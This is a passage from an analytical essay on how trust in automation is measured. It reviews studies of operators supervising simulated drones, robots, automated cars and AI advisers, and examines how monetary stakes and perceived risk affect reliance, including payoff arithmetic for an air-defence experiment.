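Muir and Moray found that distrust stays within one component. If the same holds for a commander with many machines, she could distrust one and still use the others. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment that suggests distrust can spread from one machine to others. In the experiment, 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets unaided, and an automatic recognition program labelled each target "enemy" or "friendly". The students could look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

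In half of the design, all four drones were always right. In the other half, three were always right and one was right 70 per cent of the time. Some students received the accuracy rates in advance and feedback after each response, while others received neither.

Students who had the bad drone and no information trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about the same amount. Shaw took this as evidence of "system-wide trust", in which people judge a group of machines as a unit and one bad member lowers their trust in the rest. However, those students could identify the bad drone only by looking at photographs and remembering which drone had mislabelled them. Some of them may not have known which drone was at fault, in which case distrust did not spread from it to the others.

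That explanation doesn't fit the informed students, whose ratings did separate the bad drone from the good ones. The information improved their accuracy only slightly, though, and the overall pattern of performance stayed much the same. Apparently, they could tell which drones deserved trust but didn't make full use of that knowledge.

Unlike the dairy equipment, the drones were identical to one another. A pump and a heater do different jobs, so an operator has little reason to expect one to share the other's faults. But if four drones run the same recognition program, an error by one is some evidence that the others will make it too, and a cautious supervisor might reasonably doubt them all. Shaw suggested testing whether a mixed set of machines would encourage people to judge each one separately.

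The voices a system uses may also affect trust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez and colleagues, 2022) simulated a smart home in which one of several components became less and less reliable. Trust in all the components changed when they shared one voice, but fell only for the failing component when there were four voices. The number of voices did not affect how people used the components, so here too trust ratings changed without a change in behaviour. Experience may also affect trust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced pilots' trust in the reliable ones.

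### Is trust an explanation?

Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, have argued that trust is a folk concept without scientific standing, as are mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around her). They object that such words label behaviour without explaining it. Suppose an air-defence crew ignores a correct alarm, and an investigator concludes that they had lost trust in the computer. If his only evidence is that they ignored the alarm, his conclusion just restates what happened. It also cannot be proved wrong, because if the crew had obeyed the alarm, he would have said that they trusted the computer.

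Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can model them computationally. They also argued that an operator's trust, like the other two concepts, is distinct from how well she does the task.

The plant experiments mostly avoid circularity. Operators rated their trust separately from choosing a control mode, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. Muir's prediction about the order in which trust develops was testable, and the data refuted it. An investigator who has only a record of the crew's behaviour is in a much worse position than Muir and Moray were.

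A narrower version of the objection may still apply to the questionnaires. The students rated dependability by how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and overall trust by how far they trusted the pump. Most people would take these as nearly the same question. Jieun Lee's finding that dependability predicts trust better than anything else, with up to 92 per cent of the variance explained, may therefore reflect only the similarity of the two questions. The students' ratings of competence and responsibility also correlated at .79, so it is doubtful that they were judging two separate qualities.

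The timing of the ratings is also a problem, because Jieun Lee's students rated the pump after each run, when they had already used or rejected it. A student who had just spent the run on manual control might have given the automatic pump a low rating partly to justify that choice. John Lee's model is less vulnerable to this problem if it can predict the next choice from earlier ratings, but a trust rating may still partly reflect the operator's intention to switch.

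### What the participants could lose

Jieun Lee paid each student 2,460 yen for a session of about three hours, with no bonus for a good score and no penalty for a bad one. If the main vat ran dry, a program crashed, but no real milk was spoiled. The students said in interviews afterwards that they cared about their scores. But they knew that nobody could get hurt. Lee suggested that this might be one reason predictability counted for so little in the simulated plant, whereas a 2018 study of professional rail operators found it important. Rail operators work with real trains and can't overlook small errors.

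The students in the drone experiment, like those at the simulated plant, had little at stake. A wrong "friendly" or "enemy" label meant only a wrong answer on a computer task, and Shaw acknowledged that it is hard to ensure that people in a laboratory have anything at stake.

In Gao and Lee's model, stakes can change behaviour even if trust stays the same. They expected a higher threshold for important or risky decisions, because people would deliberate for longer before switching. If the threshold in the worked example rises from 27 to 40, the confident operator never takes over from the faulty pump. Her trust still falls towards 20 while her self-confidence stays at 60, so the difference never exceeds 40. Someone running a real dairy might have a higher threshold than a student, or might take over at the first sign of trouble to save the milk. An experiment in which a mistake has no real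 consequences can't show which of these would happen.

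## What a study of trust must contain: stakes, and awareness of them

The students at the simulated dairy had no money or milk to lose, so it is unclear whether their ratings and choices show trust. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed requirements that help to decide such cases. He was writing about explainable AI, a field in which researchers add an explanation to a program's output and ask people whether they trust the program more. He objected that researchers usually count a rise in trust as a success without knowing whether the program deserves it. He also objected that they tend to measure trust by questionnaire, which records what people say about their trust but not what they would do.

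### Miller's requirements

Participants must do a task whose outcome the researcher can measure, such as labelling tracks at an air-defence post, rather than just give an opinion about the tracker. They must also risk losing something if they trust a bad machine or distrust a good one, and they must know about that risk. In 1970, Herbert Kee and Robert Knox argued much the same about the study of trust and suspicion.

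To observe trust in behaviour, the researcher must also let participants choose whether to rely on the machine, so a crew under orders to use it would not be suitable.

Miller added that researchers testing whether an explanation or some other aid improves people's trust must vary how trustworthy the machine is, and know or estimate by how much. Suppose a new display raises a crew's average trust in the tracker from 60 to 75 out of 100. The display has probably helped if the tracker gets 95 labels in 100 right, but has made misuse more likely if it gets only 50 right. A researcher who tries the display with a tracker of each kind can see whether it raises trust in the good one and lowers trust in the bad one.

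Miller described two designs that can meet all these requirements, provided that participants lose something if they choose wrongly. In one, participants practise with two machines, one of which the researcher has made worse, for example by adding random errors. They then choose a machine for each new task without seeing its answer. In the other, they practise with a single machine and then choose between it and their own judgement. Hiding the answer matters because an operator who sees "hostile" on the screen and then says "hostile" may have reached that conclusion herself. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that agreement between person and machine was still the most common behavioural measure in the papers they reviewed.

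Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, had already expressed the requirement of risk as an ordering of outcomes. In their framework, a situation calls for trust only if, for the person deciding,

value of relying on a machine that performs well > value of not relying on it > value of relying on a machine that fails.

The middle value must also be roughly the same however the machine would have behaved. For example, an operator might earn £5 if she delegates to the tracker and it is right, nothing if it is wrong, and £3 if she does the labelling herself. If she earns £3 in every case, she risks nothing by delegating. Jieun Lee's students received fixed pay, so they risked no money by delegating.

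To test these conditions, Wagner and colleagues asked 128 people online to read short stories about investing, navigation and hiring, and to judge whether a character's choice showed trust. Their answers agreed with the framework 93 per cent of the time when a situation met the conditions, but only 66 per cent of the time when it did not. Wagner and colleagues thought people tended to invent reasons for seeing trust when a story was unlike anything in their experience. If so, people will probably also fill in a trust questionnaire about a machine that can do them no harm, and researchers will not be able to tell from the answers that nothing was at stake.

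### Reported and demonstrated trust

Researchers distinguish perceived trust, which people report in a questionnaire, from demonstrated trust, which they show by their behaviour. The two are only loosely related. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of how trust ratings correlate with use of automation, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

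*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI help, found a moderate correlation (.425) between trust ratings and following the AI's recommendation, which leaves about 82 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

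A rating can rise without any change in reliance. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator switches only past a threshold, so a rise too small to reach it has no effect on reliance. A rating is also an overall impression, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) noted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. If an update makes the tracker better at recognising airliners, an operator who already accepted its airliner labels and still checks every helicopter will think better of the tracker but use it exactly as before.

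Behaviour is not necessarily a better measure of trust than questionnaires, though. Mehrotra and colleagues pointed out that questionnaires capture trust as a nuanced belief, while people may rely on a system for reasons other than high trust. Some definitions of reliance hide this problem. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers and automation, defines reliance as "the behavior that results from the attitude of trust". By that definition, the operator with forty tracks, who passed along labels she didn't believe, was not relying on the computer.

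Miller recommended using both kinds of measure, ideally with interviews as well. He wrote that "reliance without risk does not require trust", and his requirements also help to show when reliance is good evidence of trust. If people knew what could go wrong and were free to refuse, their choice to rely on the system is harder to attribute to indifference or orders.

### What researchers have put at risk

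Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from between 2012 and mid-2022, of which 46 reported user studies. Participants faced some risk in 36 of those studies (78.3 per cent). In 21 studies they gained or lost points, and in ten they could earn a bonus for performing well. Only one study used a task that was dangerous in itself, taking apart traction batteries for recycling. The studies without risk either did not discuss it or assumed that participants would behave realistically because the task, such as driving, is risky in the real world.

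Mehrotra and colleagues argued that in a study without consequences, people may rely on a system and think well of it regardless of how trustworthy it is. That makes it difficult to claim that they demonstrated trust. Mehrotra and colleagues also wanted participants to be aware of the stakes throughout the experiment so that they could adjust their actions to the risk. The argument applies only to demonstrated trust because, as Mayer and colleagues argued, a person can trust without yet risking anything.

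The figure of 78.3 per cent also depends on counting the loss of points as a risk. Miller thought that losing points in a game was a reasonable stand-in for a small risk. He gave the example of an experiment in his laboratory where some participants created a leaderboard, and people began asking to repeat the task without pay so that they could climb it. Those people evidently had something to lose, but another participant might play the same game under the same rules and not care about the score. A researcher who records only the rules can't tell which participants care.

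About 40 per cent of the papers measured trust by questionnaire, 26 per cent by behaviour and 20 per cent by both, while the rest had no user study that measured it. Military tasks were among the most common, but 67.4 per cent of the user studies recruited people without expertise in the task, who may not know the consequences of a mistake in the real job.

Researchers seldom report whether participants understood the stakes. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but only five discussed how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants. In one of those five, the researchers explained the reward in a tutorial and tested whether participants understood it. Kaur and colleagues acknowledged that others might have explained their schemes without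 reporting it, but readers of most of these papers can't check whether participants knew what they could lose.

### Risk on either side of the choice

Participants who know that something is at stake may still see different sources of danger. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, who reviewed theories and experiments on trust in automation, distinguished relational risk from situational risk. Relational risk comes from depending on a particular agent, such as a tracker that might mislabel an aircraft, and situational risk comes from the circumstances, such as the presence of enemy bombers. They reported that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust, and that perceived situational risk affects whether people behave trustingly. The first finding is not very surprising, since believing that a machine may fail is close to distrusting it. The second is more useful because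 it suggests that people's behaviour can change for reasons that have little to do with the machine.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses a similar idea to reconcile the two standard definitions of trust. Its model treats willingness to be vulnerable, Mayer and colleagues' definition, as an intention. A person forms that intention by weighing trust as an attitude, Lee and See's definition, against perceived risk. A driver might sincerely say that she trusts her navigation system and still take her usual road at rush hour because she thinks that road is safe enough. The model also separates intention from use, as Lee and See do.

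The model by Wisniewski and colleagues draws partly on the theory of Mayer and colleagues, but the two define perceived risk differently. For Mayer and colleagues, a person takes the risk of relying on someone if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, so more perceived risk means less reliance. For Wisniewski and colleagues, perceived risk is what the person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help. A driver who expects a terrible jam on her usual road therefore perceives a high risk and is more likely to follow the navigation system. Both effects are plausible because relying on a machine and refusing to rely on it can each be dangerous.

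Suppose a computer labels an approaching aircraft "friendly". Two operators, Anna and Beth, both believe such labels are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each can accept the label or telephone the next post, whose staff always know the answer, but a call takes her eyes off the screen for a minute. Anna thinks an intruder could only photograph the runway, a loss of 10 units. Beth has heard that intruders are carrying bombs, and puts the loss at 200. On a quiet night, both put the loss from a minute away from the screen at 2 units.

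| | Expected loss from accepting the label | Cost of checking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, quiet night | 10% × 10 = 1 | 2 | Accepts |
| Beth, quiet night | 10% × 200 = 20 | 2 | Checks |
| Beth, twenty aircraft approaching | 10% × 200 = 20 | 50 | Accepts |

An experimenter who raises the stakes can't predict whether reliance will rise or fall without knowing which choice participants think has become more dangerous. Anna and Beth would report the same trust in the computer, but on the quiet night only Anna relies on it. Later, twenty aircraft approach at once, and Beth thinks that a minute's inattention would lose 50 units. She now accepts the computer's label too, although the night has become more dangerous and her trust has not changed.

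### Stakes that nobody notices

Carol takes over from Beth on a night when the intruders really are carrying bombs. She shares Beth's opinion of the computer, but she believes that the aircraft on her screen are part of an exercise. She therefore expects no loss from a wrong label and accepts every label at once, as she did in last week's drill. The real stakes are the same for her as for Beth, but they don't affect what she does. An investigator who knew about the bombs but not about her mistake might conclude that she trusted the computer completely.

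Wagner and colleagues ran into this problem when they staged an emergency. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, in some cases after moving in circles in a nearby room. While the participant was reading, harmless smoke filled the corridor and set off the fire alarms. The robot then pointed away from the entrance the participant had used, contradicting an exit sign. Of the 29 people who had seen it make mistakes, 27 followed it or stood beside it. All 13 who had seen it perform well followed it.

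The participants' explanations make it unclear whether these results show extreme overtrust. Several people dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. Wagner and colleagues accepted that the situation might not have met their own conditions for trust. On the questionnaire, 81 per cent said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they had apparently inferred this from what they had just done, so their answers don't settle the matter.

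### What money measures

Money is the easiest stake for a researcher to control. Miller cited evidence that small bonuses change people's decisions in economic games, even among anonymous online workers, and concluded that an experiment with bonuses measures trust. But he warned against generalizing from such an experiment to high-stakes decisions.

One objection to paying participants is that their choices may reflect appetite for risk instead of trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), each participant received 100 points, exchangeable for money, and could send any number of them to an AI. The AI received three times that number and decided how many to return. The researchers used the number sent as their behavioural measure of trust.

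Suppose two players both think there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI will return half of what it receives, and a 30 per cent chance that it will return nothing. A player who sends all 100 points would then expect to get back 105 (70 per cent of 150), while a player who keeps them is certain to have 100. A cautious player may keep her points while a gambler sends them all, even though both expect the same of the AI. To separate trust from caution, a researcher could offer the same odds with dice in place of the AI. A player who also refuses the dice is probably cautious rather than distrustful of the AI.

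Stuck and colleagues included willingness to take risks in their model of trust. Wagner and colleagues regretted not measuring it in their experiments, and thought the measure should match the kind of risk involved. A wealthy person may gamble freely with money but avoid emotional risks. Similarly, an air-defence operator's choices in a game for money may not predict well how she would act with her life at stake.

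Kaur and colleagues were also concerned that pay may displace the stakes of the decision itself. Someone who plays a doctor for 50 cents per correct diagnosis has a reason to be accurate, but no particular reason to fear missing a fatal disease more than giving a false alarm. Unless the payment scheme penalizes the missed disease more heavily, the participant's stakes differ from a doctor's.

### Do higher stakes change reliance?

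Some researchers have varied the stakes directly. In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Satterfield compared trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from images of virtual creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus by performing badly, while the other read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

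Johnson expected the group with more at stake to trust the AI less and follow fewer of its wrong recommendations. When using the AI, this group took longer over each diagnosis than the other group, but followed more of the wrong recommendations. The two groups' median trust ratings were identical. The attitude-and-intention model allows for this, since people with equal trust may act differently if they perceive different risks. Johnson suggested that people who could not verify their own judgement might have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

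The evidence for this effect is not strong. The difference in over-reliance was small to medium, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis limited to cases where the participant had initially been right and the AI wrong. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear whether the second group felt that more was at stake. To keep the whole bonus, the first group needed only 75 per cent accuracy, while the second needed 90. Participants in the second group may have relied on the AI because they doubted they could reach 90 per cent alone.

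In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by contrast, participants asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when they had money at stake. This doesn't contradict Johnson's result, because asking for advice differs from accepting wrong advice already on the screen. Kaur and colleagues found similarly mixed results in earlier work. In one study rewards affected over-reliance, while in another the amount at stake had no effect on laypeople's trust in a model, at least within a small range. Stakes may matter a good deal in all these tasks without pushing people in the same direction.

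### Stories in place of stakes

A vivid story may partly substitute for a real stake. Wagner and colleagues had people find their way out of a simulated maze online, with a robot guide if they wanted one. In one version, participants received about $2 and could earn up to $1 more by getting out quickly. In another, they had no bonus but were told that they would survive an imaginary emergency only if they found the exit in time. After the robot had guided participants badly once, the share who chose to follow it again fell by 30 per cent in the bonus version and by 50 per cent in the emergency version. In the emergency version, the fall also roughly matched the fall in reported trust.

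Participants apparently cared more about the death of a character on a screen than about a dollar. If so, Miller's requirement of risk should not be read as a requirement for payment, because what matters is whether participants care about the outcome. But the difference could have other explanations. Many of those who kept following the bad robot for a bonus said they didn't trust it but thought it better than no guide. The emergency may have changed how participants viewed going alone, as well as how much they cared about getting out. They may also have been acting out what they thought a sensible person would do in an emergency.

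*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found clear differences in trust, although its participants had almost nothing to lose. Twenty students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The documents were invented, the email account was a test account, and every student received $20. The students were told to use the agent, so the study did not test whether they would choose to rely on it.

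Even so, the students' trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, when the agent emailed a professor, and they strongly wanted it to ask before acting. They reacted less strongly when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the researchers had classed that task as having higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues attributed the difference to emails being visible to others and impossible to take back. The students seem to have responded to an embarrassment they could easily imagine, and the researchers' classification of the stakes did not match well with the risk the students perceived.

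### The ethical limit on stakes

Experimenters rely on small sums and stories partly because ethics boards restrict the risks they can impose. Wagner and colleagues thought this might be why so little research had examined the effects of different kinds of loss. They noted that participants in trust experiments tend to risk only money, which in their experience often isn't enough to make people think about risk.

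Participants who risk money in trust studies usually risk only a possible gain. Miller wanted bonuses to come on top of base pay, so that a participant who trusts the wrong machine still leaves with more money than she brought. Penalties might feel more serious, since people tend to be more sensitive to losses than to gains. Kaur and colleagues reviewed one scheme that added 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, but they questioned whether penalties raise the stakes or only introduce ethical concerns.

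Deception lets a researcher make participants believe that something is at stake without putting them in danger. Johnson's participants thought they could lose their bonuses, but everyone received the full £4.50, an explanation of the deception and a chance to reconsider their consent. The method depends on participants believing the researcher. Those who suspect a trick, like the people who dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment, will act as though nothing is at stake.

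Researchers can also study people whose work already puts them in danger, such as military pilots, but doing so gives researchers much less control over the machine. Miller thought that his methods would not work in field studies where researchers could not vary the machine's trustworthiness. Nobody could ethically give a crew in combat a worse tracker without telling them, just to see whether they noticed. Investigators may establish after an accident how well a system was working, but they can't learn from this how the same crew would have treated a better one.

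## An air-defence simulation with participants' own money at stake

Psychologists at George Mason University gave each participant $50 before a simulated air-defence task, and anyone who did badly stood to lose $10 or $40 of it. Most researchers who put money at risk offer a bonus that participants might fail to earn. Participants defended the airspace with an autonomous teammate and could take over its work at any time, so the researchers could see whether people with more to lose left less of the work to the teammate. Satterfield described the experiment in a doctoral dissertation, defended in November 2016, and published it the next year with Carryl Baldwin, Ewart de Visser and Tyler Shaw. Shaw then described it in the final report to the US Air Force that also covers the experiment with one bad drone among four.

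### Why not simply play a trust game?

The researchers expected trust to fall as the stakes rose, partly because of an experiment by Perkins and colleagues (2010) in which participants planned a driving route with a program that recommended one. Perkins and colleagues varied the risk by changing the hazards described along the road, and participants relied on the program less when the hazards were worse. But nobody would actually drive the route, so a bad choice had no real consequences.

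Stories about danger don't always have that effect. Lyons and Stokes (2012) gave people a military navigation task with advice from a machine and from a person. Participants relied more on the machine when the threat of attack was high. But the human adviser gave no reasons and, under high threat, always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may have relied on the machine because the person's advice was bad rather than because of the danger.

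Economists have long studied trust with real money. Berg and colleagues introduced the trust game in 1995 with two human players, under much the same rules as the later game in which participants sent points to an AI. In their review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues noted that participants often play the trust game after they finish working with a machine, so that the amount they send measures the trust they have built up.

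Shaw discussed a related game, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Shaw cited two objections to using such games to study trust in autonomous systems. The first player's decision may reflect her appetite for risk, and a single exchange of money has little in common with continuous teamwork.

The evidence on whether appetite for risk explains trust is mixed. According to *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of these experiments, Houser and colleagues measured players' attitudes to risk separately and found no systematic relation between those attitudes and their decisions to trust. The attitudes did explain players' choices when known odds replaced the other person's decision. So players seem to treat trusting a person differently from taking a gamble.

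Fear of betrayal may be part of the difference. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* compares the lowest chance of a good outcome that people would accept when relying on a partner with the lowest they would accept from a similar gamble. It found that 44.6 per cent of participants required better odds from the partner, on average 65.4 per cent against 41.4 per cent for the gamble. But 32.1 per cent required better odds from the gamble, and the average difference across all participants was only about 4 percentage points. A drone that misses its target has not betrayed anyone in the usual sense, so a game that partly measures fear of betrayal may be a poor guide to how people treat drones.

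The researchers also drew on studies in which the second player of the ultimatum game accepted low offers more readily as the stakes rose. This is weak support for their prediction. Rejecting an offer of $1 out of $10 costs the player $1, but rejecting $100 out of $1,000 costs her $100, so she may accept the larger offer because refusing it is more expensive. She also knows what she will receive, so she doesn't need to trust anyone. Even for the trust game, *The determinants of trust*, a study of large samples in six OECD countries, describes the earlier evidence on stakes as mixed. Some experiments found that stakes made little difference, while others found that people became less trusting as stakes rose.

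Neither game lets a player watch her partner at work and change her mind. In the trust game, she cannot take the money back once she has sent it. An air-defence operator can leave a target to the machine, see the machine performing badly and take the target back. The George Mason researchers wanted a task in which people depended on a partner in this way and could lose something real, and they wanted to measure trust by what people did.

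### Eight drones and fifty dollars

The thirty participants each played one seven-minute scenario in a simulator called Dynamic Distributed Decision Making. Enemy targets appeared and headed for a no-fly zone. The participant had four drones to protect an area on the right of the screen, and the autonomous teammate had four to protect an area on the left. Participants could send their own drones into the teammate's area and destroy enemies there. Shaw counted each intervention as a sign of distrust.

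The researchers randomly assigned participants to lose either $10 or $40 if they finished below a score set after extensive pilot testing. They chose $40 because Harinck and colleagues (2007) had found that people are averse to losing only sums at least that large. If that is right, the $10 group may hardly have minded losing the money.

This design comes much closer than the simulated dairy to meeting Miller's requirements, because participants had something to lose and could take work away from the machine. However, every participant left with at least $10 more than they had brought, and it is uncertain whether losing money received a few minutes earlier feels like losing wages. Shaw did not report asking participants how much risk they felt.

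### More interventions, fewer incursions

Participants with $40 at stake intervened in the teammate's area more often than those with $10 at stake, and fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone. But they did not score significantly higher. More enemies got through on the teammate's side than on the participants' side.

Shaw drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. He called performance superior under high risk because there were fewer incursions. He also suggested that people in high-risk situations may rely too little on automation and "unnecessarily increase their own workload", because their additional interventions had not significantly raised their scores. But if those interventions prevented incursions, the extra work was necessary, at least for someone who cares mainly about keeping enemies out.

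The results are also statistically uncertain. Shaw presented them in graphs without test statistics, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence for each difference is. The difference in scores was not significant, but with only thirty participants, the study may well have missed a real advantage for the higher-risk group. If each group had fifteen members and the true difference was half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect, the experiment would detect it only about one time in four.

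It is also unclear whether participants' feelings about the teammate changed with their behaviour. Shaw wrote that the researchers used questionnaires and counted interventions, but reported no questionnaire ratings for this experiment. Satterfield described the dissertation as having mixed findings on whether trust decreases with risk. Interventions did rise with the stakes, so some other result presumably did not fit the prediction.

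Two other experiments from the same Air Force grant each had sixty people defend ships from missiles with a partner they believed to be either human or autonomous. In one, participants who set goals and clarified roles with the partner beforehand reported more trust and scored higher than those who had only played a cooperative version of Tetris with it. In the other, participants told to treat the partner as a teammate reported more trust than those told to treat it as a tool, but performed no better. The word "teammate" may therefore have raised trust in the drone experiment too, though equally in both groups.

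Ratings and behaviour did agree in the driving experiment reported in *How Can I Trust You?*. Forty people rode in a simulated automated car and could watch videos while it drove. On one trip the weather was sunny and the car drove well. On the next there was heavy rain, the car swerved slightly four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. (They all received full pay in the end.)

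| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the videos | 42% | 27% |

These differences are large, but the money may have contributed little to them. A driver has good reason to doubt a car that swerves in the rain, whatever she is being paid. In the drone experiment, by contrast, the two groups differed only in the size of the possible loss, so the teammate gave neither group more reason to doubt it than the other.

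### When an intervention pays

Whether the participants intervened too often depends on the points scheme. Red enemies were worth twice as much as orange ones.

| Outcome | Red enemy | Orange enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Participant destroys it in her own area | +50 | +25 |
| Teammate destroys it in the teammate's area | +50 | +25 |
| Participant destroys it in the teammate's area | +30 | +15 |
| Enemy reaches the no-fly zone | −30 | −15 |

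Suppose a red enemy enters the teammate's area. The teammate will destroy it with probability p, and the participant would destroy it with probability q if she took over. Assume for now that only one of them gets to try. If she leaves it to the teammate, she can expect

50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30 points.

If she intervenes, she can expect

30q − 30(1 − q) = 60q − 30 points.

Intervening is better only if 60q is greater than 80p, which means p must be below 0.75q. An orange enemy halves both amounts, so the rule is the same. For example, a participant who hits 80 per cent of her targets should intervene only if the teammate hits fewer than 60 per cent. Even a participant who never misses should leave the enemy to any teammate that succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

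The rule includes the two hit rates and the points, but not the $10 or the $40. If both groups had the same skill, saw the same teammate and tried only to score as many points as possible, they should have intervened equally often, so the higher-risk group's extra interventions look like a mistake, unless the $10 group was intervening too little.

Under this scheme, a group could also let fewer enemies through without scoring higher. Suppose a participant intervenes against four more red enemies and destroys them all. One would otherwise have reached the no-fly zone, so she gains 30 points instead of losing 30, an improvement of 60. The teammate would have destroyed the other three, earning her 50 points each, but she gets only 30 each by intervening, 60 fewer in total. Her score is unchanged, although there is one fewer incursion.

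That may be what happened, though Shaw did not report the teammate's hit rate. The higher number of incursions on its side suggests it was less effective than the participants, but perhaps not by enough to justify taking over. If participants hit 80 per cent of enemies and the teammate 70 per cent, for instance, more would get through on the teammate's side, but participants would still do better to leave those enemies to the teammate.

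### What the rule leaves out

A participant who sends drones to the left of the screen may miss an enemy on the right. Suppose that each intervention reduces her chance of destroying a red enemy in her own area by d. Destroying that enemy rather than letting it through is worth 80 points, so the distraction lowers her expected score by 80d. She should then intervene only if p is below 0.75q − d. If she hits 80 per cent of her targets and the distraction lowers her chance of destroying the enemy in her own area by 10 percentage points, the teammate's hit rate must be below 50 per cent, rather than 60, before she should intervene. This strengthens the case that the $40 group intervened too much.

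On the other hand, she might be able to let the teammate try before deciding. If she waits and the teammate misses, its chance of destroying that enemy may be close to zero, and any reasonable chance of hitting the enemy herself is better. A participant who intervened only in these cases would be using the teammate sensibly, but a count of interventions would treat each one as distrust and wouldn't distinguish her from someone who never let the teammate try.

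The cash threshold may matter more than either of these complications. Participants were told to score as many points as possible, but their money depended only on whether they reached the set score. Suppose a participant is 20 points short and only one red enemy remains, in the teammate's area. The teammate has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it, and the participant has an 80 per cent chance.

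| | Leave it to the teammate | Intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points | +26 | +18 |
| Chance of losing the money | 30% | 20% |
| Expected loss with $10 at stake | $3 | $2 |
| Expected loss with $40 at stake | $12 | $8 |

To maximize points, she should leave the enemy to the teammate. But a hit by either of them would bring her up to the set score, so she is more likely to keep her money if she intervenes. If she were 40 points short, she would have to rely on the teammate, even if it was a very poor shot, because her own hit would earn only 30 points.

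Intervening cuts the expected loss by a third in both groups, so it is the safer choice regardless of how much a person could lose. But the more they could lose, the more effort intervening is worth. It saves an average of $1 for someone who could lose $10 and $4 for someone who could lose $40. If rushing across the screen feels as bad as losing $2, intervening is worthwhile only for the second person, even if both trust the teammate equally.

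### Under-reliance or prudence?

Shaw interpreted the additional interventions as a possible sign of under-reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. Given the arithmetic, they could also have been prudent. Deciding between these readings would require knowing the teammate's hit rate, when participants intervened, and how many people in each group lost their money. If fewer people in the $40 group fell below the line, intervening may have been a good way to protect their money even if the group's average score was no higher.

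The judgement also depends on the 20 points that participants gave up when they destroyed an enemy the teammate would have destroyed. The researchers included this loss to make participants think about whether to intervene. In a real air defence, it matters little which drone destroys a bomber. A commander might accept three needless interventions to stop one bomber from reaching the airfield, as long as her crew was not neglecting its own sector. By that standard, the group with fewer incursions did better. If missiles were scarce or the crew was overloaded, needless interventions would be a serious problem, and she might prefer the group that left more to the machine.

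Shaw concluded that trust differs in situations of high risk, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, that people who stand to lose more money intervene more. Kohn and colleagues, who include Shaw and de Visser, were more cautious in their later review. They treated intervention as a sign of distrust, partly because Lee and Moray had found operators reluctant to switch between manual and automatic control, and overcoming that reluctance takes some distrust. But they warned that people become more self-reliant when risk is high, and that operators can intervene more easily when their workload is low. They therefore advised researchers to combine behavioural measures with more direct ones, such as questionnaires.

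A better version of the experiment would vary the teammate's quality as well as the stakes, and ask participants to estimate the teammate's hit rate. If participants intervened more as the stakes rose but their estimates stayed the same, the money would have made them more cautious without changing their opinion of the machine.

### Experience of failure

Satterfield's second study examined whether people's experience with the automation changes how they respond to risk. As Satterfield had predicted, participants who had seen the automation fail in training trusted it less. This result was clearer than the mixed findings on risk.

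The points rule could explain why the two might differ. A failure in training gives the operator a reason to lower her estimate of p, the chance that the teammate will succeed. If she hits 80 per cent of her own targets and her estimate for the teammate falls from 90 per cent to 50, she should stop leaving enemies to the teammate and intervene. Standing to lose $40 instead of $10 gives her no reason to change that estimate. An operator whose trust follows the evidence should therefore respond to failures even when a change in stakes does not affect her trust.

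But the effect of a failure may not last. On a third trip in *How Can I Trust You?*, the automated car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust ratings fell by about a third on average, and by similar amounts whether the failures came early or late in the trip. When the car drove properly again, trust recovered fully among those who experienced the early failures.

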